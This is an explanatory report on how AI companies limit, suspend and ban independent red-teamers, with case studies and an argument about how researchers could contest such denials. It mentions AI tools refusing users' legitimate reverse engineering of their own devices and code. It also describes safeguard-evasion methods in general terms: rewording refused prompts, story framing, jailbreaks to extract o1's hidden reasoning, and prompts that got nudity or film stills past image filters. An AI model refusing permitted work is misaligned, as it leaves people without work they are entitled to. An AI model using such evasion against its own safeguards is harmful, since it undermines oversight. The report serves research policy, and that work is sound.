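# How Safety Researchers Can Challenge AI Companies That Deny Them Access

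## How AI companies grant, limit and withdraw access

Most of the strongest AI models run on their developers' servers, and the public uses them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Independent researchers, who are neither employed nor commissioned by the developer, test these models for safety flaws, for instance by checking whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon or leak private data. Deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws is called red-teaming.

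An independent researcher works through an account that the developer controls. The developer can refuse a request, restrict or suspend the account, ban the user or withdraw a special permission. Any of these steps is a denial of access if it stops the testing. The researcher's options depend first on the contract that governs the account and how the developer enforces it.

### Why a test needs an account

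*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the prominent AI models require an account, whereas anyone can query a search engine without logging in. Their outputs are also visible only to the person who asked, whereas many social media posts are public. An outsider therefore can't find out how a model behaves by reading what it has told other people. She has to produce the outputs herself on the developer's machines, where the developer can monitor what she does.

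Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model privately, so the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. The researcher also gets a fixed copy and can examine its internals. A closed model can change or disappear between two experiments, and when it doesn't answer, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model itself produced no answer, or the interface cut the answer short.

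Studying open models is not a full substitute for access to closed ones. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers prefer to red-team systems that already have millions of users, because flaws in those systems pose immediate risks. Researchers also can't learn much about the filters a company has added to its model by testing a different model they have downloaded.

### The contract behind the account

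The terms of service are the contract between the company and its users, and the usage policy is the part that lists permitted and forbidden uses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the company's usage policy part of the contract, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) requires users to follow its usage policies. A user who sends a forbidden prompt therefore breaches the contract, and the company can close the account or sue.

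Which contract applies depends on how the researcher accesses the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have one set of terms for individuals who use the chatbot and another for API customers. Both companies restrict automated use under the consumer terms, so a test that sends thousands of prompts by script should run through the API, under the business contract. OpenAI also has *Service terms* (2026), which override its other agreements where they conflict. Google has general terms, extra terms for particular services and a separate policy for generative AI. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five AI companies' rules as of November 2025 in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, and found it hard to work out which of Google's documents applied to which product.

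The clauses that matter most to a red-teamer concern safeguards, reverse engineering (working out how a system is built by taking it apart) and the termination of access. They appear in the two contracts above, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's general Terms of Service (2026). The clauses refer to jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request so that the model drops its restrictions, and prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that the model reads.

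| Company | Getting round safeguards | Reverse engineering | Ending access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbids "circumventing our safeguards" | Forbids attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" | If OpenAI determines that the user broke the rules, or that the use "could cause risk or harm" |
| Anthropic | Forbids bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaks, "without prior authorization from Anthropic" | Forbids users to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" the services | "at any time without notice to you if we believe" there was a breach |
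| Google | Forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside its own testing programs | Forbids it when the aim is "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information" | If users "materially or repeatedly breach" the terms, if their conduct causes harm, or if the law requires it |

All three companies soften the reverse-engineering ban where the law requires it. None of them makes a general exception for safety research.

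OpenAI comes closest to naming such research outright. Its list of forbidden uses includes "unsolicited safety testing", which it doesn't define. The phrase could mean using ChatGPT to probe someone else's product uninvited, since it appears a few lines below a ban on breaking into other people's systems. It could equally mean probing ChatGPT itself. The same page permits research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits OpenAI sets on training other models, so a researcher who measures how often a model gives dangerous advice is arguably doing something both permitted and forbidden. OpenAI does grant exceptions to "specific partners", case by case. The policy also bars getting round safeguards to extract a model's protected reasoning, which rules out one way of checking whether that reasoning matches the model's answer.

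Anthropic's ban on compromising computer systems exempts security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test. This protects someone who uses Claude to look for holes in her own software, but not someone who looks for holes in Claude without Anthropic's permission, because Anthropic owns it. The consumer terms also prohibit any conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could include testing that leads to an embarrassing paper, though Anthropic might hesitate to use the clause that way if it values its reputation.

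Under Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the company "may make exceptions" on educational or scientific grounds, among others. The word "may" leaves the decision to Google, so a researcher can't know beforehand whether it will grant an exception.

Davidson and colleagues concluded from the rules that research showing how easily users can breach a model's guardrails would be prohibited, whether or not it was called red-teaming. They did not count bans, so their finding concerns what companies are entitled to do and not how often they do it. The current wording of the rules gives no reason to revise the conclusion.

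### From refusal to legal threat

The mildest response is a refusal, which can come from the model or from a filter around it. In April 2026 a security researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of the version-control tool Git. The reply, printed in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), was an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". But Anthropic writes in the policy itself that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Someone who reads both will reasonably wonder whether blocks count against their account.

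According to the same message, a user who kept hitting the block could type a command to switch to an older model, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a May 2025 date in its name. Switching is a nuisance for ordinary programming, but it defeats the purpose of a safety test, because results from the old model don't show what the new one will do.

Warnings come next. Google notifies users in the product or by email once it has confirmed a violation, according to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. After repeated violations, Google can restrict the person's use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. Many people also keep their email and documents in that account, so a researcher who tests Gemini from a personal account risks losing access to those as well as to Gemini.

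A suspension removes access to an account temporarily, and a ban removes it permanently unless the company reverses it. Companies' promises about notice vary widely. Google promises to warn users in advance when reasonably possible, give its reason and let them respond. It makes exceptions where doing so would cause harm, break the law, or compromise an investigation or the security of its services, and it could plausibly invoke the security exception against almost any jailbreak test. Anthropic's consumer terms allow termination without notice. OpenAI offered business customers better terms in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, promising to make reasonable efforts to notify them first and to cooperate in promptly restoring access once they had fixed the problem. All three companies accept appeals.

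After Anthropic ends a researcher's access, it may delete the material in her account, which can include the transcripts she would need to defend herself. It also forbids using another account to get around a ban and lending access to a banned person, so a colleague who lets her finish the experiments on his login puts his own account at risk.

Some researchers also have special permissions, which a developer can withdraw separately from their ordinary accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI run vetted access programs that relax certain restrictions for users who have passed a check. If a developer withdraws that permission, the researcher may still be able to use the chatbot but not continue the experiment. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions cover only the approved partner, use and conditions, so a project that takes up a new question may no longer be covered, even if OpenAI has made no decision about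 it.

The most severe measure is the threat of legal action. Consumers who sign up with Anthropic agree that breaking its usage rules causes irreparable harm, and they give up the right to oppose an injunction, a court order to stop. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, but exempts requests for an injunction against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

A company doesn't have to take these steps in order. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to warn users or to throttle (slow down), limit, suspend or terminate their access as soon as it suspects a violation, and doesn't commit to trying the milder measures first.

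### Classifiers, reviewers and the problem of intent

In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register the applications they built on its models and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Other companies similarly let people in and monitor what they do. The vetted access programs bring back some advance checks for a few sensitive fields.

AI companies monitor users mostly with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists them alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Some classifiers run while the user waits and can block an answer immediately. Others flag an account for further review. According to Google's *abuse monitoring* documentation for cloud customers, safety classifiers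 detect suspicious activity, and Google may then log the customer's prompts to check whether a violation occurred. Human reviewers handle part of the work, since no staff could read everything users type. None of the three companies promises in its terms and usage policies that a person will read the conversation before the company shuts down an account.

A good safety test looks like an attack. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a red-teamer has to ask it. When it refuses, she rewords the question, tries a language with little training data, presents the request as part of a story and sends hundreds of variants. Someone who wanted to make the nerve agent would do the same. The two differ in who they are and what they do with the answer, but the prompts don't show either. Saying she is a safety researcher hardly helps, because an attacker can say that too.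 Finding a more serious flaw also makes her logged activity look worse.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) concedes that cybersecurity restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction for good-faith work". It notes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from someone patching a program or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI also warned that its new monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it was still calibrating them.

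### Who counts as authorized

The text of a prompt doesn't reliably show what a tester intends, so the companies rely on permission. Anthropic requires prior authorization, Google requires participation in one of its programs, and OpenAI's rules refer to "unsolicited" testing. Two groups of outsiders can meet that standard. Commissioned testers work at the developer's invitation, often before a model's release. Participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, may test whatever the company has included in the scheme's scope. Independent researchers have neither kind of permission. They choose their own targets and questions, which makes their findings independent but also puts them outside the rules. A bounty hunter who tests outside the published scope is also breaking the rules, even if the prompts are the same.

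Becoming authorized may not be easy. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved one's chances of getting into its access programs, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. Their evidence was informal conversation among themselves and their colleagues, and it dates from early 2024, so it can't show how the companies choose researchers today. They also objected that a company that selects its own testers has a conflict of interest, because it can favor those whose views suit it. A better admissions process wouldn't remove that conflict.

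## What has happened to researchers who lost access

Outsiders usually learn about a ban from the banned user's posts. Three cases are documented well enough to trace from the test to the outcome: Midjourney's bans of the artist Reid Southen in the winter of 2023–24, OpenAI's warnings to people who probed its o1 model in September 2024, and OpenAI's ban of a security researcher known as log4j in October 2026. For each of several smaller cases, the only source is one person's account.

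### Midjourney and the film stills

Southen is a concept artist whose credits include *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. In December 2023 he tried an early release of version 6 of Midjourney, a service that makes images from text descriptions. When he entered short prompts that named a film, Midjourney produced images almost identical to shots from it, including one very close to a well-known still from *Joker*. He posted the results on X.

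Midjourney revoked Southen's privileges and wiped his history before the day was over, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his newsletter the next day. According to The Decoder, Southen said that Midjourney had also removed him from its group on the chat platform Discord and that images had disappeared from his account because of his comments.

Marcus and Southen then ran further tests together and published them in January 2024 in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They wanted to know whether somebody could infringe copyright without meaning to, so they stopped naming films in their prompts. Descriptions that mentioned no film or character still produced recognizable pictures of Darth Vader and Luke Skywalker. The single word "screencap" produced images that closely resembled frames from well-known films. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognizable characters.

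Science News Explores' *Does AI steal art or help create it?* reports that Midjourney shut down Southen's account three times during this work, and that each time he paid for a new one. Marcus and Southen add that the company kept his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues wrote that he got no warning or justification. They put the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars, and said blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is one of their co-authors, so their description doesn't independently confirm his.

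He contested the bans by publishing. He and Marcus don't describe an appeal to Midjourney, although Longpre and colleagues found evidence that the company had an appeals process. Nobody has reported that Midjourney reinstated him. Just before Christmas, the company apparently added a clause to its terms forbidding the use of the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, under threat of "legal action or a permanent ban from the Service". In another clause of its December 2023 terms, it warned users that if they knowingly infringed and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

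Marcus and Southen pointed out that the new clause could discourage red-teaming or rule it out. Testing whether Midjourney reproduces protected images requires trying to make it do so, which the clause forbids. Yet the "screencap" prompt later stopped working in the same way, and Science News Explores wrote that Midjourney had probably fixed it in response to this kind of testing.

Marcus and Southen concluded that Midjourney "apparently sought to suppress our findings". The timing is consistent with this, since Midjourney first banned Southen on the day he posted his first results. But a moderator might also have banned him simply for producing copies of copyrighted films. The later bans are weaker evidence of a motive, because a company that has banned someone has a reason to close any replacement accounts, whatever they contain. Still, the pair got similar results from OpenAI's image generator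 DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, and they report no ban there.

Midjourney removed other testers besides Southen. The Debrief reported that the company banned a user named Boucher, who had exposed its ability to generate nude images. That same week the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, got nudity out of Midjourney with prompts as bland as "beach party photos", without triggering its filters. Earlier, Midjourney had banned a user who made realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives, for a series on how AI would change blackmail. The Daily Dot quoted that user complaining that creative or repeated prompting could get round the safeguards. This user's case is harder to defend than Southen's, because fake pictures of real people can hurt them even if the maker only means to warn.

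### Warnings about o1's hidden reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI hid the raw text of that reasoning from users. Some users immediately tried to extract it with jailbreaks and prompt injection.

OpenAI responded with emails that told recipients to "halt this activity", as 80 Level reported, and threatened to take away their access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* quotes the conditional threat: "Additional violations of this policy may result in loss of access". The users therefore got notice and a chance to stop before they lost access, which is more than Southen got.

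Marco Figueroa of Mozilla was among the recipients and complained on Twitter. Another user posted that writing "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger the email. This was a guess, since users couldn't see what had triggered it. If the user was right, the filter was reacting to particular words as well as to attempts at extraction.

The recipients objected, but the rule is still in OpenAI's usage policy. The company may have had a legitimate concern, since a competitor might want the reasoning to train its own model and would send much the same prompts as a safety researcher. After the email, a safety researcher who tried again risked losing their account.

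### The Samsung television

log4j was using an AI model as a tool, whereas Southen and the o1 users were testing the models themselves. He had bought a 2025 Samsung television and worked out how its software operated with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Borja (2026), in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, reported his conclusion that Samsung's sets record sound and take screenshots in order to target advertising.

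*禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest timeline. Two days after he published his work on the television, on October 23, log4j announced that OpenAI had deactivated his account for "cyber abuse". He lost access to a balance of about $500. He protested that he had never used OpenAI's models to look for malicious vulnerabilities or to write exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities), and had only reverse engineered his own devices.

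OpenAI's notice listed a category of violation but apparently not the prompts or project that had caused the ban, so he had to work out what to defend. The obvious candidate was the television project, but OpenAI's terms forbid reverse engineering of its own services, not of a Samsung product.

The first sign of a change came on October 26, after the veteran open-source programmer Eric S. Raymond attacked the AI companies' safety policies. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that it was fixing the problem (Koebler, 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*). Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users*, attributed this view to OpenAI as a whole, although the reply Koebler quotes is one engineer's post.

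On November 3, eleven days after reporting the ban, log4j posted an email from OpenAI. The company wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologized and restored the account. As 凤凰网 noted, the email mentioned neither reverse engineering nor any change of policy. It corrected one decision but didn't explain what OpenAI would allow others to do, so people with similar projects had only Gogineni's post for guidance.

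The ban looks odder when compared with an earlier project. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes an experiment from April in which a team gave Codex a command line inside a television's browser application, along with the matching source code. Codex then gained root access, or full control of the device. That was a successful attack, which log4j denied attempting, and Phan thanked OpenAI for being a partner in the project. OpenAI had approved this more aggressive work in advance. log4j had no such approval, and nothing he wrote in his prompts could have replaced it.

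### Cases with a single witness

Other reports from users are less complete. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a penetration tester describes two warnings from OpenAI. The tester has 12 years' experience breaking into clients' systems, with permission, to find weak points, and used Codex to build attack tools and show clients how serious their vulnerabilities were. OpenAI lifted the first warning after the tester appealed and explained the work, but upheld the second, dated June 14.

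The tester says that every target was an authorized system and doesn't know what triggered the warning. Something in the later work may have broken a rule, or two reviewers may have judged similar work differently. The post doesn't include enough information to tell which, but OpenAI has logs that could show it. An upheld warning also matters later, because OpenAI tells users that continued violations after a warning can lead to permanent deactivation.

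dev.ua covered the case of Denis Kirev, a developer who lost his OpenAI account. By his account two things came together: he was running tests that sent the same prompts over and over with small changes, and somebody had got hold of his API key, the credential that lets a program use an account. OpenAI's automated systems took the combination for distillation, which means collecting one model's answers in order to train another. Kirev was testing software, not investigating AI safety. But safety tests also involve many near-identical prompts, so the same systems could plausibly flag them.

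In the autumn of 2026, Koebler found more users who said that OpenAI had warned them or restricted their accounts after they asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. Others reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had begun to refuse such work. Most of them wanted to repair a device or remove advertisements from it, so these cases are closer to ordinary use than to research. But they suggest that log4j's ban was not an isolated error. Gogineni's remark about difficult decision boundaries also supports this, since a badly placed boundary will affect everyone who works near it.

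### Who tells the story, and what publicity changed

The strength of each case as evidence depends on who describes it and whether the company has responded. By that standard, only log4j's case is well established, because OpenAI admitted the mistake in writing.

| Case | Source of the account | The company's explanation | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southen (Midjourney) | Southen and his co-authors | None, by their account | Three bans and stricter terms |
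| o1 users (OpenAI) | Recipients of the emails | A policy violation, stated in the email | Warnings; the rule remains |
| log4j (OpenAI) | log4j, who posted OpenAI's apology | First "cyber abuse", then an admitted error | Account restored after 11 days |
| Penetration tester (OpenAI) | The tester alone | "Cyber abuse" | One warning lifted, one upheld |
| Kirev (OpenAI) | Kirev, through a news site | Suspected distillation, by his account | Ban; he changed how he tests |

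Southen's account is one-sided, but it may still be accurate, and anyone can inspect the images he published to support it. Outsiders can't check the company's reason for banning him. A banned user sees only the notice, if there is one, and has to guess the rest. When a company says nothing, the user's version is the only public one. That may sometimes be unfair to the company, though it could correct the account more easily than anyone else.

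Publicity probably helped log4j. The press reported his findings within two days of his announcement, a famous programmer attacked the AI companies' policies the next day, and an OpenAI engineer, Gogineni, replied in public. It is less clear that the attention led OpenAI to restore his account. Gogineni was responding to a general complaint, and OpenAI was already working on the faulty blocks by then. An ordinary review might have restored the account in the same eleven days. OpenAI did not explain its decision in its email.

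The other cases suggest that publicity is not a dependable remedy. Southen published an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with a well-known co-author, but there is no report that Southen's access was restored. The technology press covered the o1 emails within days, but the restriction remained. The penetration tester's first warning was resolved after a private explanation, without any press coverage.

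Southen's and log4j's findings also embarrassed different companies. log4j's reflected badly on Samsung, so OpenAI could restore his account with little harm to itself. Southen's suggested that Midjourney itself had trained on copyrighted films and exposed its customers to lawsuits. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference is discouraging for safety researchers, because their findings nearly always concern the company that controls their account. Publicity is also less likely to help researchers with few followers.

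### Evidence that researchers hold back

Bans may also have a chilling effect, in which people who were never banned avoid doing or publishing research because they fear sanctions. Longpre and colleagues give the most detailed description of this effect in AI research, and their evidence again came from informal discussions.

They described several ways researchers hold back. Researchers often use the same account for several projects, so one risky experiment that gets it suspended can disrupt them all. Many therefore wait until someone else has tried a kind of test, then stay close to what that person did. Some prefer milder attacks, or study text when images or a model's use of outside tools might reveal worse problems. Researchers who find something may show it only to a few close contacts, which delays public warnings and makes the work harder to reproduce. Nobody had told them clearly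 whether to notify the company before publishing or whether they could release their prompts.

This is a plausible account by people who know the field, but it is not a survey. The authors acknowledged that their sample was skewed toward researchers who had gone ahead with safety work. It left out those who had decided against it, including anyone deterred by legal uncertainty, whose experiences matter most in a study of chilling effects. The discussions could therefore understate the problem. They could also overstate it, since the authors were arguing for new protections and one of them had been through the Midjourney bans himself. The paper doesn't show which bias is larger.

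"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which developed the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney did so most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, which is reasonable, but readers therefore can't check whether the suspended work resembled Southen's or was something that most people would want a company to stop. The paper also says that many researchers were hesitant to red-team OpenAI's models even though the company's enforcement was often lax. If so, much of the deterrence came from the written rules and uncertainty about them. The paper describes early 2024, and the log4j case and Koebler's reports suggest that OpenAI's enforcement has since become stricter, at least for work that looks like hacking.

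Fear of losing access may also affect which models researchers study. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the red-teaming they knew of targeted OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama. Llama was popular partly because researchers could download and test it without risking an account. But they may also have chosen it for convenience, and the popularity of OpenAI's models shows that many researchers took the risk.

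The evidence is clearer that restrictions push people toward other models. Koebler reported that people who reverse engineer devices were moving away from the big companies' products to avoid bans and guardrails. 凤凰网 reported that after an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The guardrails flagged the analysis as an attack and blocked much of it. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the intruder.

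Hugging Face got its work done, and running the model in-house also kept the attack data and credentials on its own systems. Switching models works well when the model is only a tool, but under the same restriction, a researcher studying Claude itself has to either give up the study or do it at her own risk.

Nobody has published a figure for how many AI researchers have lost access, or for how many have dropped a project because they feared losing it. For social media, Longpre and colleagues cite a rough figure from a 2023 news report, in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. AI companies couldn't easily count the researchers they have banned, because their systems often can't distinguish researchers from attackers. A survey could give a better estimate if it also reached people who had considered testing a model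 and decided not to.

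## What makes a denial of access open to challenge

Anyone who loses an account can complain, but the company doesn't have to reconsider. Contestability is the extent to which a person affected by a decision can learn the reasons for it, respond to them, and have someone review and correct the decision. Lawyers developed the idea mainly for government decisions. According to *Challenging the Machine*, published by CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, the US Constitution requires contestability for a wide range of government decisions.

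Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest decisions that AI makes or helps to make. They model it on due process, the legal tradition of fair procedure, and see merit in applying it to private companies too. A ban that begins with a classifier's warning is such a decision, even if an employee approves it.

### The parts of a challenge

To challenge a denial, a researcher first needs a rule that she could have known before she ran the test. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term, so she can't show that her work falls outside the ban, and a reviewer has no clear standard to apply.

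She also needs to be told that the company has restricted her access. A ban is obvious, but quieter measures are easy to miss. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to tell users when this happens. Without that notice, a safety tester would record Opus's answers as Fable's and publish a wrong result, not knowing there was a decision to contest.

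Notice is of limited use without reasons. A full statement of reasons names the rule, the conduct that broke it and how the company reached its decision. The researcher with the Samsung television, log4j, was given only the charge of "cyber abuse" and had to guess what to defend.

The user must then have a chance to answer, because she may know things that aren't in the logs. Denis Kirev, the developer whom OpenAI suspected of copying its model, says somebody had got hold of his API key. If so, OpenAI could see what the account had done but not who was using it.

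Someone with the power to reverse the decision has to consider the researcher's answer. In June 2026, Anthropic's appeals staff couldn't have restored a foreign user's access to Fable 5, however good her case, because the US government had ordered the restriction.

The reviewer should also be independent. A company can assign the appeal to an employee who had no part in the ban, so that nobody is defending their own mistake, but that employee still works for a company with an interest in the outcome. If Reid Southen had appealed his Midjourney bans, any reviewer there would have been judging a man whose published images exposed their employer to lawsuits.

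Without a deadline, a company can refuse a request for access by never answering it, which leaves the researcher with no decision to appeal. Longpre and colleagues described applicants to research access programs who might hear nothing.

The last part is a remedy. Anthropic may delete a user's material after ending her access. If she wins her appeal a month later but her account is empty, she has still lost the experiment. A full remedy would return her transcripts and any unspent balance, and remove the violation from her record.

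Fourteen civil-society organizations, including Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, turned most of these parts into detailed expectations for internet platforms in the second version of *The Santa Clara Principles* (2021). Under the principles, a notice should identify the content, cite the specific clause, and explain how the company detected the problem and how to appeal. Users should be able to read the notice even after losing their accounts. On appeal, a person who wasn't involved in the first decision should consider any new information and explain the result. Companies should give users a timeline and consider faster appeals when the material is time-sensitive.

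Twelve major companies, including Google, have endorsed the principles. They apply fairly well to AI accounts because they cover suspensions as well as deleted posts, although a notice would have to identify a conversation instead of a post. They are weakest on independence, since review by an outside body appears only as something that "may" be important "in the long term".

The parts can also be more or less definite. Kaminski and Urban distinguish a contestation rule, in which lawmakers or regulators set details such as time limits in advance, from a contestation standard, whose meaning somebody works out later. Google's promise to warn users when reasonably possible resembles a standard. It gives Google room to deal with emergencies, but a user who got no warning can't easily tell whether Google broke its promise.

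### Transparency, explanations, support and safe harbors

A company can be very transparent and still give a banned user no way to challenge the ban. Figures on how many accounts it closed and how many appeals succeeded help the public judge the system as a whole, but a researcher can't learn from them why she lost her account. A company might also handle every appeal well in private and publish nothing.

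An explanation helps a researcher who has been denied access, but it doesn't reopen the decision. Dignum, Michael and colleagues write in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that contesting a decision involves more than providing an explanation. A company could tell her exactly which prompts its classifier had flagged and still refuse to consider that one of its own teams had approved them the week before.

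Customer support can sometimes get an account restored. But a support agent may have no duty to decide whether the ban was right and no standard for judging it, so the outcome can depend on which agent reads the message.

A safe harbor is a company's promise, made in advance, not to punish certain research. It changes the rules but not the procedure for enforcing them. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and several co-authors noted that a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. Even a promise not to suspend accounts needs a way to appeal, because someone has to decide whether a particular test qualified. Their proposal therefore includes an appeals process.

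### How much procedure a ban deserves

More procedure isn't always better. If a company had to hold a hearing before every ban, attackers could keep working until the hearing ended. American courts handle a similar trade-off with a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

Eldridge received disability benefits. A state agency reviewed a questionnaire he had completed and reports from his doctor and an independent medical consultant, then told him it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. He disputed this in a letter. The agency confirmed its finding, the government stopped the payments, and Eldridge sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

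The Court ruled against him. To decide how much procedure the government owed, it considered three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard

Constitutional due process binds governments, not private companies, so a researcher can't invoke *Mathews* against OpenAI or Anthropic. But the test is still a useful guide to what a fair company would do. Suppose a company bans a researcher halfway through a study of its newest model.

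A banned researcher's private interest is moderate by the Court's standards. The Court thought that a disabled worker probably needed the money less than a welfare recipient, since disability benefits didn't depend on poverty and other public aid was available. The researcher can likewise use other models for everyday work. But she is worse off than Eldridge in one respect. He would have received back payments if he had won his case later, while she can't recover the weeks she lost or a version of the model that the company has since changed.

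Her case is strongest on the risk of a mistake. The Court was reassured that disability decisions usually depend on standard reports by medical specialists, which are easy to document. A ban for misuse often depends on the user's intent, and a researcher can send the same prompts as an attacker. Hearing from the user should therefore prevent more mistakes than a hearing would have in disability cases.

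The hearing needn't be in person. A researcher could email a research protocol dated before the tests, an ethics approval or an earlier report to the company. But the Court accepted written submissions partly because people could see from the questionnaire what information mattered, and could also see the evidence the agency had relied on. A researcher who has only been told "cyber abuse" doesn't know what information matters and can't see the company's evidence.

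Reviews cost the company money, and leaving an attacker connected during one is dangerous. The company therefore has good reason to suspend access first and review afterward when the suspected misuse is serious, and not to give every banned spammer a long investigation. But reviews also benefit the company. As Lawfare's article on *Challenging the Machine* notes, a challenge to one decision can uncover errors in the whole system. A filter that wrongly blocks one researcher is probably blocking others who haven't complained.

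On balance, the test supports a quick written review after the suspension. The company would show the researcher which conversations it had flagged and keep her data until the review ended. If the suspected misuse is less dangerous, such as making images that may infringe copyright, a warning before suspension makes more sense, because another week of access would do little harm.

### When the company didn't make the decision

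In the cases discussed so far, the company that closed the account also decided to close it. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the decision was not its own.

Anthropic had released Fable and Mythos on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

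A researcher's nationality determined what she could challenge. The government's order barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic could not restore their access. The order didn't cover Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign nationals. Anthropic could in principle have accepted proof of nationality from Americans, though it described no such option when it announced the shutdown. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also lost access while it was testing the models.

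Users could hardly have known the rule in advance. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* then raised stronger doubts. Someone who uses Fable sends text to a server and reads the reply but never receives the model, and the export rules have generally treated cloud computing as a service they don't cover. The Commerce Department also cited a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from all countries.

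The order also came with little explanation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Rozenshtein also reports a different account from David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to respond before the order, but its users had no such chance under either account.

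Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's administrative actions has 45 days to appeal, and receives a written decision with reasons. A foreign researcher could argue that this includes her, although the bureau might reply that it directed the order at Anthropic. But the bureau's own under secretary decides the appeal, with no deadline beyond "a reasonable time", and the order normally stays in force during the appeal.

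An appeal would therefore have gone to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, even though his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had sent the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler later told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and hadn't needed one. A court would be more independent, but the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the person challenging the order might have to answer reasons she isn't allowed to read.

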